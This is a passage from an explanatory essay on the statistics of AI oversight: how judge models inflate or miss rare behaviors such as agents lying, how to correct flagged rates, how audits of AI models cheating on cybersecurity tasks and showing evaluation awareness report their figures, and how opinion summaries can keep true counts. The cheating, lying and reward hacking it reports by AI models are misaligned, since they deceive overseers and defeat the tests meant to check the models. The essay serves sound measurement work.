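The judge slightly understates the rate of the most common behavior and overstates the rate of the rarest about fiftyfold. This also makes improvement hard to see. If developers cut the rate of lying tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02 percent, the reported rate would fall only from 1.18 to 1.02 percent.

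The false alarms arise when transcripts are flagged, before a model writes the report. Even a perfectly faithful summary of the flagged transcripts would therefore report that the agent lied in more than 1 percent of sessions, and most of its examples would be false alarms. At five minutes per transcript, a reviewer would need about 83 hours to check the 998 false alarms.

Tests of a judge can easily miss this problem. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's ratings of how concerning a conversation was with human ratings and found a strong rank correlation of 0.84. But they used the same 200 conversations, half of which the safety tools had flagged. In such a sample, a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would make only about one such mistake, so it would look excellent.

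A judge that misses most cases causes the opposite problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines agents that handle transactions, a judge model caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and in one test it flagged nothing. Suppose 100 transcripts contain ten defects and the judge has a one-in-five chance of catching each. It will miss all ten about 11 percent of the time, and in those cases a report based on its flags would show no defects. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate.

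### Correcting the flagged rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests for rare diseases, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction. It uses the test's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it detects, and its specificity, which is the share of clean cases it does not flag. In the example, sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.99.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction for judge models. Flags come either from real cases or from false alarms, so

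flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top of the fraction subtracts the false alarms that the judge would produce if the behavior never occurred. The bottom adjusts for missed cases, and for the fact that only clean transcripts can produce false alarms. In the example,

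(0.01178 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00178 ÷ 0.89 = 0.002

which is the true rate of 0.2 percent.

The answer is exact because the example supplies exact error rates. Real overseers have to estimate those rates from hand-labeled transcripts, and when a behavior is rare, a tiny error in the false-alarm rate makes the result badly wrong. The next table keeps the flagged rate at 1.178 percent and the sensitivity at 90 percent.

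| False-alarm rate that overseers assume | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.42% |
| 1.0% | 0.20% |
| 1.2% | −0.02% |

The formula produces an impossible negative rate whenever the flagged rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less here. If overseers assumed a sensitivity of 80 percent instead of 90, the corrected rate would be 0.23 percent.

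Estimating the false-alarm rate precisely enough requires checking many honest transcripts. Suppose staff check 1,000 and find that the judge wrongly flagged ten. Their estimate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Over that range, the corrected rate falls from 0.8 percent to −0.7 percent. They would need about 38,000 honest transcripts to estimate the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, and even that margin is half the rate they want to measure.

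*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. It also shows how to divide the hand-labeled examples between real and clean cases to narrow the interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this approach in a different field. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In a hand-labeled set, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers accounted for the uncertainty in both figures when calculating their results. With three errors in 94, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 9 percent. A rate in that range may be low enough for measuring something common, but it is far too high for measuring a behavior that occurs in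 0.2 percent of transcripts.

The correction also becomes unstable if the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the confidence interval can widen sharply when the formula's denominator is small. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.9 has a denominator of 0.1, which multiplies any error in the flagged rate by ten. If the judge does no better than guessing, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states a nonzero denominator as a condition for using the formula and compares the formula with alternatives.

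Developers who measure a judge's error rates on one model's transcripts may also want to reuse them for the next model, which is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Suppose two models lie equally often, in 0.2 percent of sessions, but the newer one writes in a way that raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 1 to 1.5 percent. The measured rate of lying rises from 1.18 to 1.68 percent, and developers might report that the new model is 42 percent more dishonest.

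For rare behaviors, having people read a random sample of the flags is often better, and it doesn't require knowing the false-alarm rate. If they read 300 of the 1,178 flags and find that 46 are correct, the full set probably contains between 130 and 230 real cases. Dividing by a sensitivity of 90 percent to account for missed cases puts the true rate between about 0.15 and 0.25 percent.

This does not address the lies the judge misses. In the example, it missed 20 among 98,822 unflagged transcripts, so a random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would probably include none of them. Testers can plant lies to measure how many the judge catches, but planted lies may be easier to spot than real ones.

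### A percentage of what?

Many published findings about AI behavior are first presented to readers in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports in its executive summary that the model "rarely" refused harmless requests and that its rate of harmless responses was "slightly lower" than its predecessor's. "Slightly lower" could describe a fall from 99.9 to 99.7 percent or from 90 to 88 percent. The card also covers the evaluations behind these phrases, but someone who reads only the summary has to guess the numbers.

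Headlines can omit even more information about how common a behavior is. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute tested five models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reported the result under the headline *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Readers can conclude from this that each model cheated at least once, but not whether it cheated in one run out of 1,000 or in every run.

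Percentages help only if readers know what they are percentages of. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of cheating on cybersecurity tests. The first found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs, the second in 3.4 percent of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own audit of 22 models in 37.1 percent of successful runs. The first figure has a different denominator from the other two. Models in Kouremetis's audit passed in 41.5 percent of runs and passed without cheating in 26.1 percent, so they passed by cheating in about 15 percent of all runs. That is still about 50 times the first audit's figure, so the denominator explains only a small part of the gap. The audits also covered different models. Despite the paper's title, one of Kouremetis's 22 models did not cheat under the standard instructions.

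*Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, is clearer because it defines its measure and gives a figure for each of 20 models, so readers don't have to interpret a word like "rarely." The measure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

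Someone retelling the result can still lose track of the denominator. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says Astra cheated "in just 0.8% of scenarios". That can't be right, because there were 25 scenarios and cheating in just one would be 4%.

An average can also hide whether a failure is isolated. Astra's 0.8 percent could mean that it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, or that it cheated occasionally in many scenarios. The first would suggest a problem with a particular situation, and the second would suggest a weak general tendency to cheat. Overseers would need the rate for each scenario to tell which.

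Failure rates from staged tests also depend on how the tests were designed. In one audit report, Anthropic estimates how often each failure arose but advises caution because its search "was deliberately aimed at finding interesting failures". The auditors also often adapted scenarios to the models they were testing. A failure that occurs in 30 percent of such runs may almost never happen in ordinary use, or it may happen in situations the auditors never thought of.

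Even a rate with a clear denominator can be hard to interpret if the behavior has a complicated definition. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a rate of 43 percent for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema calls its prevalence "surprisingly unclear". A judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and the 43 percent are those that scored 6 or higher, which required evidence that the awareness affected a specific choice. Transcripts in which the model recognized the test but did not act on it would score lower, so the share with any recognition could be well above 43 percent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

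Some collections of incidents can't show how often AI systems misbehave, because the total number of sessions is unknown. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 incidents of misbehaving agents from public posts, which a model sorted by type and severity. The model rated 121 of them, or 3.4 percent, as severe. That is a share of the incidents people chose to post about, and the 121 severe cases could have come from a million sessions or a billion. Even a summary stating that "3.4 percent of agent failures are severe" would be too strong, because few people post about minor failures. The collection is still useful for learning what can go wrong, and its publishers describe the incidents as reports rather than verified events.

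### Does the evidence from opinion summaries carry over?

Tamkin and colleagues' test of Clio comes closest to checking frequency directly. They generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right topic. On a second set, with 18 harmful or otherwise concerning topics, its accuracy was 84 percent. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to overlapping topics and to Claude's reluctance to write or discuss such material.

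The reconstructed shares closely followed the true ones, but the average topic made up about 5 percent of the conversations. The shares of rare topics are harder to estimate. Suppose one of 20 topics accounts for only 0.1 percent of conversations, and Clio misplaces 6 percent of the conversations on other topics, spreading them evenly among the wrong topics. About 0.3 percent of all conversations would land in the rare topic by mistake, making it look four times as common as it is.

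The test also covers only counts. It doesn't show whether a model describing an agent's behavior in prose uses "occasionally" and "often" correctly, or what overseers conclude from those words. The concern about prose reports comes mainly from research on reviews and consultations, which applies to AI oversight better in some respects than in others.

The comparison with review summaries fits best where one model reads many summaries and writes an overall account, as in the second stage of the system for monitoring computer use, because this works like summarizing reviews in batches. It fits less well where a tool labels each transcript separately and a program adds up the labels, since the tool's false alarms are then likely to matter more than a model's difficulty with counting.

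The instructions also differ, since a product summary is supposed to describe a product in general, while a model used for monitoring is instructed to look for harm. This probably makes oversight reports overstate how common harm is. Clio tends to keep the more harmful requests from long conversations, which is consistent with this. A developer reporting on its own product may instead have an incentive to understate harm when wording the executive summary.

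Overseers also have an advantage over shoppers, because they can often open the original transcripts. The reports that Sumers and colleagues describe cite specific interactions so that reviewers can check the model's conclusions. This makes it fairly easy to catch a reported violation that never happened. But to learn whether a real violation happened once or 50 times, reviewers have to read transcripts that the report didn't cite.

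## Which methods keep a summary true to the counts?

Researchers have tried several ways to make summaries reflect how common each opinion is. The simplest method changes only the model's instructions, so the model still has to estimate how common each view is. Other methods choose among several drafts, retrain the model or select its input. The strictest methods count the opinions first and use the model only to put the results into words.

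### Telling the model to count first

*REFER* builds on psychology experiments in which people reasoned better with counts, such as three cases in eight, than with abstract probabilities. Its prompt instructs the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write "a balanced summary that accurately reflects the frequency of these opinions".

The researchers tested this on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews. A third of the sets had four positive and four negative reviews, and the rest had six of one kind and two of the other. The table shows the percentage of summaries that failed a test of proportional representation.

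| Model | Ordinary prompt | Count first | Step by step | Step by step, count first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58% | 59% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 53% | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 62% | 56% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 60% | 58% | 56% |

The instruction to count, by itself, made four of the five models slightly worse. It helped the larger models a little when combined with an instruction to think step by step, and had similar effects when combined with instructions to be fair or unbiased. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't benefit. In one published example it skipped the counting, while the 70B version counted first as instructed. Even in the best case, more than half the summaries failed. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

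On sets of 30 political tweets, the failure rate stayed at about 65 to 67 percent with almost every prompt. Two-thirds of these sets were lopsided, so the models may have failed nearly all the lopsided sets and passed nearly all the even ones.

The fairest summaries came from a prompt that supplied the correct counts, which suggests that the models had more trouble counting than writing. But instructions about balance can have side effects. Li and colleagues tried an earlier prompt with such instructions on three small models. It made coverage more even, but a judge model usually preferred the summaries written without the prompt. For Gemma 2 9B, the original summaries' win rate on factual accuracy was 51 percentage points higher than their loss rate.

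*REFER*'s prompt also counts reviews only as positive or negative, so a summary could give criticism the right share of space but fill all of it with one person's complaint.

### Writing several drafts and keeping one

DeYoung and colleagues found that the tone of summaries responds too weakly to the mix of reviews. To correct this, they had each model write five varied summaries of a film's reviews and kept the one whose tone best matched the reviews. One program estimated the share of favorable reviews, and another scored the tone of each summary. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the target was 37 percent positive. The five summaries scored between 24 and 43 percent, and the closest scored 41.

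Selecting the draft that best matched an estimated share of favorable reviews raised R-squared from 0.608 to 0.749 for PRIMERA, an older summarization model, but only from 0.808 to 0.814 for GPT-4. GPT-4 would have reached 0.914 if the method had used the true share, so its drafts often included a better match than the one selected.

Some of this gain is automatic, because the same program scored both the drafts for selection and the results. But two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA's summaries without knowing which was which, and they judged the selected draft to have the right tone significantly more often than the other version. The pairs came from films where the two versions differed most.

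The method can also produce no summary when none of the drafts fits. DeYoung and colleagues tried this on medical reviews, where the summary had to convey whether a treatment had a significant effect. GPT-4 had no acceptable draft for 45 percent of the reviews, and its accuracy on the others was only 64 percent. These results may be partly due to the target, which the program set by a majority vote of the clinical trials, while a proper analysis gives more weight to more precise trials.

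Choosing among several drafts can also make a summary more complete. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, had a small Llama model write nine summaries of one political side's articles on a topic. A second model scored the drafts for coverage and faithfulness, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. In human checks, the share of the side's main arguments that appeared in the summary rose from 35 to 41 percent. Training the model to write more like its own higher-scoring drafts raised the share to 44 percent, but the summaries still missed more than half of the arguments.

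Neither kind of selection checks whether a summary misstates how common a particular view is. A draft can have the right overall tone but exaggerate how common one complaint is, or include every argument but call the rarest one widespread. The scoring program would need a count of each view to catch these errors, and it would be simpler to give the model that count before it writes.

### Training the model to be fairer

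Li and colleagues' training method aims to make the first draft fair. The model summarizes a set of opinions, and a program identifies which groups the summary covers most and least. The program removes a few opinions from the best-covered group, about 10 percent of the whole set, and the model summarizes the rest. The process is then repeated with the least-covered group. Training teaches the model to prefer the summary with the best Equal Coverage score of the three over the one with the worst. It also gives extra weight to examples that counteract the model's consistent leanings.

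The researchers tested three small models on Amazon reviews and two collections of tweets. On average, Equal Coverage scores improved by 12 to 21 percent and Coverage Parity scores by 62 to 73 percent. The training therefore removed most of the consistent bias toward particular groups, but individual summaries remained almost as uneven as before. Unlike the prompt about balance, the training didn't reduce the summaries' quality in the judge model's comparisons.

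Equal Coverage doesn't measure whether a summary correctly states how common each opinion is, so training on that score can't make those statements more accurate. The sets also contained only 8 to 30 texts, far fewer than the hundreds of reviews behind the Amazon summaries that featured a few complaints.

### Choosing which opinions the model reads

*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* changes only the model's input. Programs label every opinion by sentiment, topic and emotion, then select a small sample with roughly the same mix of labels as the full set, a method called stratified sampling. GPT-5 summarizes only the sample. Wayfair's system does something similar.

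Using samples of 20 opinions shortened the input by about 97.5 percent. The researchers had ChatGPT list the topics in each sample and in the full set, then scored how well the lists agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Stratified samples scored 0.65 to 0.68, and random samples scored 0.57. Samples matched to the full set by sentiment alone scored 0.56, no better than random sampling, so a sample can have the right mix of praise and criticism and still have the wrong topics.

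A small stratified sample can shut out rare views completely. Two of the three versions of the method set a quota for each topic:

quota = sample size × topic's share of the full set, rounded to a whole number

In a sample of 20, a topic with a 2 percent share gets 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 places, which rounds to zero. The program will then never select an opinion mainly about that topic, while a random sample of 20 would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. With a sample of 500, the topic would get ten places.

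The method is also more likely to select opinions that use many of the common topic words, and these tend to be long. In the Amazon data, the stratified samples contained at least 50 percent more text than random ones. People who write long reviews may have different complaints from people who write a single line, even when the labels match.

### Deciding the verdict before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues settle the balance of opinion before the writing starts. A model first records whether each film review is favorable or unfavorable on up to seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. A procedure called belief merging then searches for the set of verdicts that disagrees least with all the reviews:

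total disagreement = sum over all reviews of the distance between the proposed verdicts and that review's verdicts

If 60 critics liked the plot and 40 did not, the procedure picks "favorable", because 40 critics disagree with that verdict and 60 would disagree with "unfavorable". When several sets of verdicts tie, the procedure averages them. A language model then writes a sentence for each verdict and combines the sentences into a paragraph.

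The table compares the judge model's prevalence scores (out of ten) with those for summaries the same models wrote directly from the reviews.

| Model | Directly from the reviews | From merged verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.31 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.83 | 6.23 |

The method greatly helped the two Llama models, which often wrote incomplete or unusable summaries from the full reviews. It made little difference to the Qwen models and made GPT-5 worse. A simple "favorable" leaves out information that GPT-5 had in the full reviews, such as that 40 critics disliked the plot. The method also uses a fixed list of aspects, so it leaves out complaints about anything not on the list, such as the subtitles.

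### Counting before writing

Bar-Haim and colleagues introduced key point analysis, which keeps the numbers in a summary by counting how many comments match each claim on a short list.

Suppose a town library plans to open on Sundays and close on Mondays, and 12 people comment. Six write only that Sunday opening would suit people who work during the week. Two write only that closing on Mondays would end the toddler group. One likes Sunday opening but wants to keep the toddler group, and one thinks staff should have Sundays off. Another writes, "People say the staff won't want to work Sundays, but my sister works there and can't wait." The last person complains that the front door is too heavy to open from a wheelchair.

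| Claim | Comments that support it |
|---|---|
| Sunday opening suits people who work during the week | 7 |
| Closing on Mondays would end the toddler group | 3 |
| Staff should have Sundays off | 1 |
| None of these | 2 |

The numbers add up to 13 because one comment supports two claims. A model could turn the table into this summary: "Of the 12 people who commented, seven said Sunday opening would suit people who work during the week. Three worried about losing the toddler group, and one wanted staff to have Sundays off. Two made other points."

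The model no longer has to estimate how common each opinion is, and a simple program can check every number in its text against the table. Tang and colleagues' system also groups comments before it writes, and its smaller counting errors suggest that grouping first helps.

### Where the counts can still be wrong

The counts depend on how the list divides opinions into claims. If the library's list had separate claims for commuters, parents and shift workers, the seven supporters of Sunday opening might split into groups of three, two and two. The toddler group would then appear to tie for the most common concern, even though no comment had changed.

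Broad claims have the opposite effect. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) compares the themes that a model and a human analyst found in the same 291 passages. The model's themes averaged about 47 coded items each and the analyst's averaged 21, so a rare concern would be easier to miss in the model's themes. How well models and people agree also depends on the question. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compares GPT-5 with human coders and reports agreement scores from 0.31 to 0.89, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

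Matching comments to claims can also produce wrong counts. The comment about the sister mentions the objection that staff would work on Sundays, but only to reject it. A tool that matched comments by subject would count it as support and double the objection's total. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), which analyzes text written by models, guards against this error by having a judge model label the claims a text asserts separately from those it raises only to refute.

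Even the data that researchers use to test key point analysis contains matching errors. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) had new annotators check a standard benchmark. The annotators accepted only 68 percent of its matches between arguments and key points. At that rate, a claim with 100 listed supporters would have about 68, plus any that the matching missed. The annotators accepted 86 percent of the matches made by Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model not specially trained for the task.

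That comparison doesn't prove that the model counts better. The annotators checked only the matches each source had made, so a model that skipped every doubtful comment would do well on this check and still undercount. Each of the three topics also had only one annotator.

The annotators judged nearly half of the benchmark's key points redundant. For example, they reduced five arguments for compulsory childhood vaccination to two: that it saves lives and that children should not suffer from preventable diseases. They treated "protects others" as part of saving lives, but someone else could reasonably count it as a separate argument.

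These flaws also distort research on the method. Researchers usually score a system by how closely its key points resemble the benchmark's, so a system with a better list can get a lower score because its list differs.

Some comments fit no claim. In the benchmark, 9 to 10 percent of arguments were matched to no key point. When annotators reviewed these arguments for one topic, they found an existing key point for all but about a third. The comments that truly fit no claim matter most for minority views. In the library example, the wheelchair user's complaint may be the most urgent of the 12, but the table includes it only in a count of 2. Someone should read the unmatched comments, as the Scottish reviewers did when they found reasons that Consult had missed.

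Drawing up the list from a sample makes such gaps more likely. Shi and Cocarascu took two random samples of arguments about regulating social media. Both samples produced claims about free expression and harmful content, but claims about platforms' accountability came from only one, and claims about crime prevention and users' data came from only the other. If a view is missing from the sample, the list will probably have no claim for it, and counting the full set won't add one.

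*In your own words* (2026) checks the totals more directly. A model marks every survey response "yes" or "no" for each theme. For each of 24 themes, a researcher labeled 100 random responses without seeing the model's answers, and the team compared the researcher's share of "yes" answers with the model's. This shows whether the model tends to overcount or undercount. But for rare views, the check would need much larger samples and the correction for judge errors described earlier.

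### Checking a finished summary

Linking each sentence to the comments behind it helps readers catch statements that nobody made. In Mahajan's audit of the Canadian consultation, GPT-4o-mini classified three of the six sentences in the education summary as inferences that participants had not stated directly. One inference was that public infrastructure must ensure equitable access to opportunities.

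But links can make an unrepresentative sentence look well supported. The claim that customers had "mixed opinions" on a board game's ease of use would seem justified if it linked to four complaints and four compliments. The links would need to lead to all the supporting comments and show the total, so readers could see that four out of hundreds of comments were complaints.

Officials can also start from the comments and check how well the summary covers them. Mahajan's free tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, lets them upload the responses and a draft, see which groups of responses the draft covers worst, and revise it. The official Canadian summaries could be improved by this kind of measure. Six real responses that a program chose to match the spread of opinion had a Wasserstein distance of 0.594, compared with 0.706 for the education summary (lower is better), although real responses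 again have the advantage of shared vocabulary.

A summary could also state how many comments it leaves out. Mahajan's exclusion rate is unsuitable for this because its cutoff moves. A better figure is the number of comments that support none of the listed claims, which falls when someone adds a missing claim.

The people who commented can judge whether the summary includes what they meant, which these scores only estimate. An agency could send each commenter the draft and ask whether their main point is there and whether the wording is fair. In the deliberation study, people rated summaries against their own opinions in a similar way.

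These ratings are good at detecting omitted views but poor at detecting over-weighted ones. Someone whose view appears in 1 percent of comments would probably be pleased to see it fill a third of the summary, and can't know from their own comment how many others agreed. Agencies would therefore also need to check the summary's frequencies against a count. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. For example, people who feel ignored may be especially likely to answer, or may have already given up.

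### What exact counting costs

A paragraph with a number in every sentence is dull, and an accurate summary does little good if people stop reading it. Putting the counts in a small table beside the prose would avoid much of the dullness. With the table there, the prose could also explain an unusual objection at length without implying that many people share it.

Exact figures can also look more meaningful than they are. If seven of the 12 people who chose to write in support Sunday opening, "Fifty-eight percent support Sunday opening" sounds like a poll of the town. A margin of error wouldn't help, because it accounts for chance in a random sample and not for people's decisions about whether to comment. "Seven of the 12 people who commented" is just as precise and much harder to misread.

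Counting also gives more influence to anyone who can produce many comments. Suppose 1,000 people write to a council about a new road, and 100 of them oppose it. A campaign group then persuades 400 supporters to send the same letter against the road. Opposition rises from 10 percent of responses to 36 percent. Removing repetition might reduce the letter to a single comment, which would be unfair to the 400 real people who agreed with it.

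The council could report both facts: "Of 1,400 responses, 500 opposed the road, including 400 copies of one letter." This works while the letters are identical. But a language model can easily write 400 different letters, and an accurate count would include them all, whether or not 400 people sent them. Checking identities would stop one person from posing as 400, but to learn how many residents oppose the road, the council would have to survey a random sample of them.
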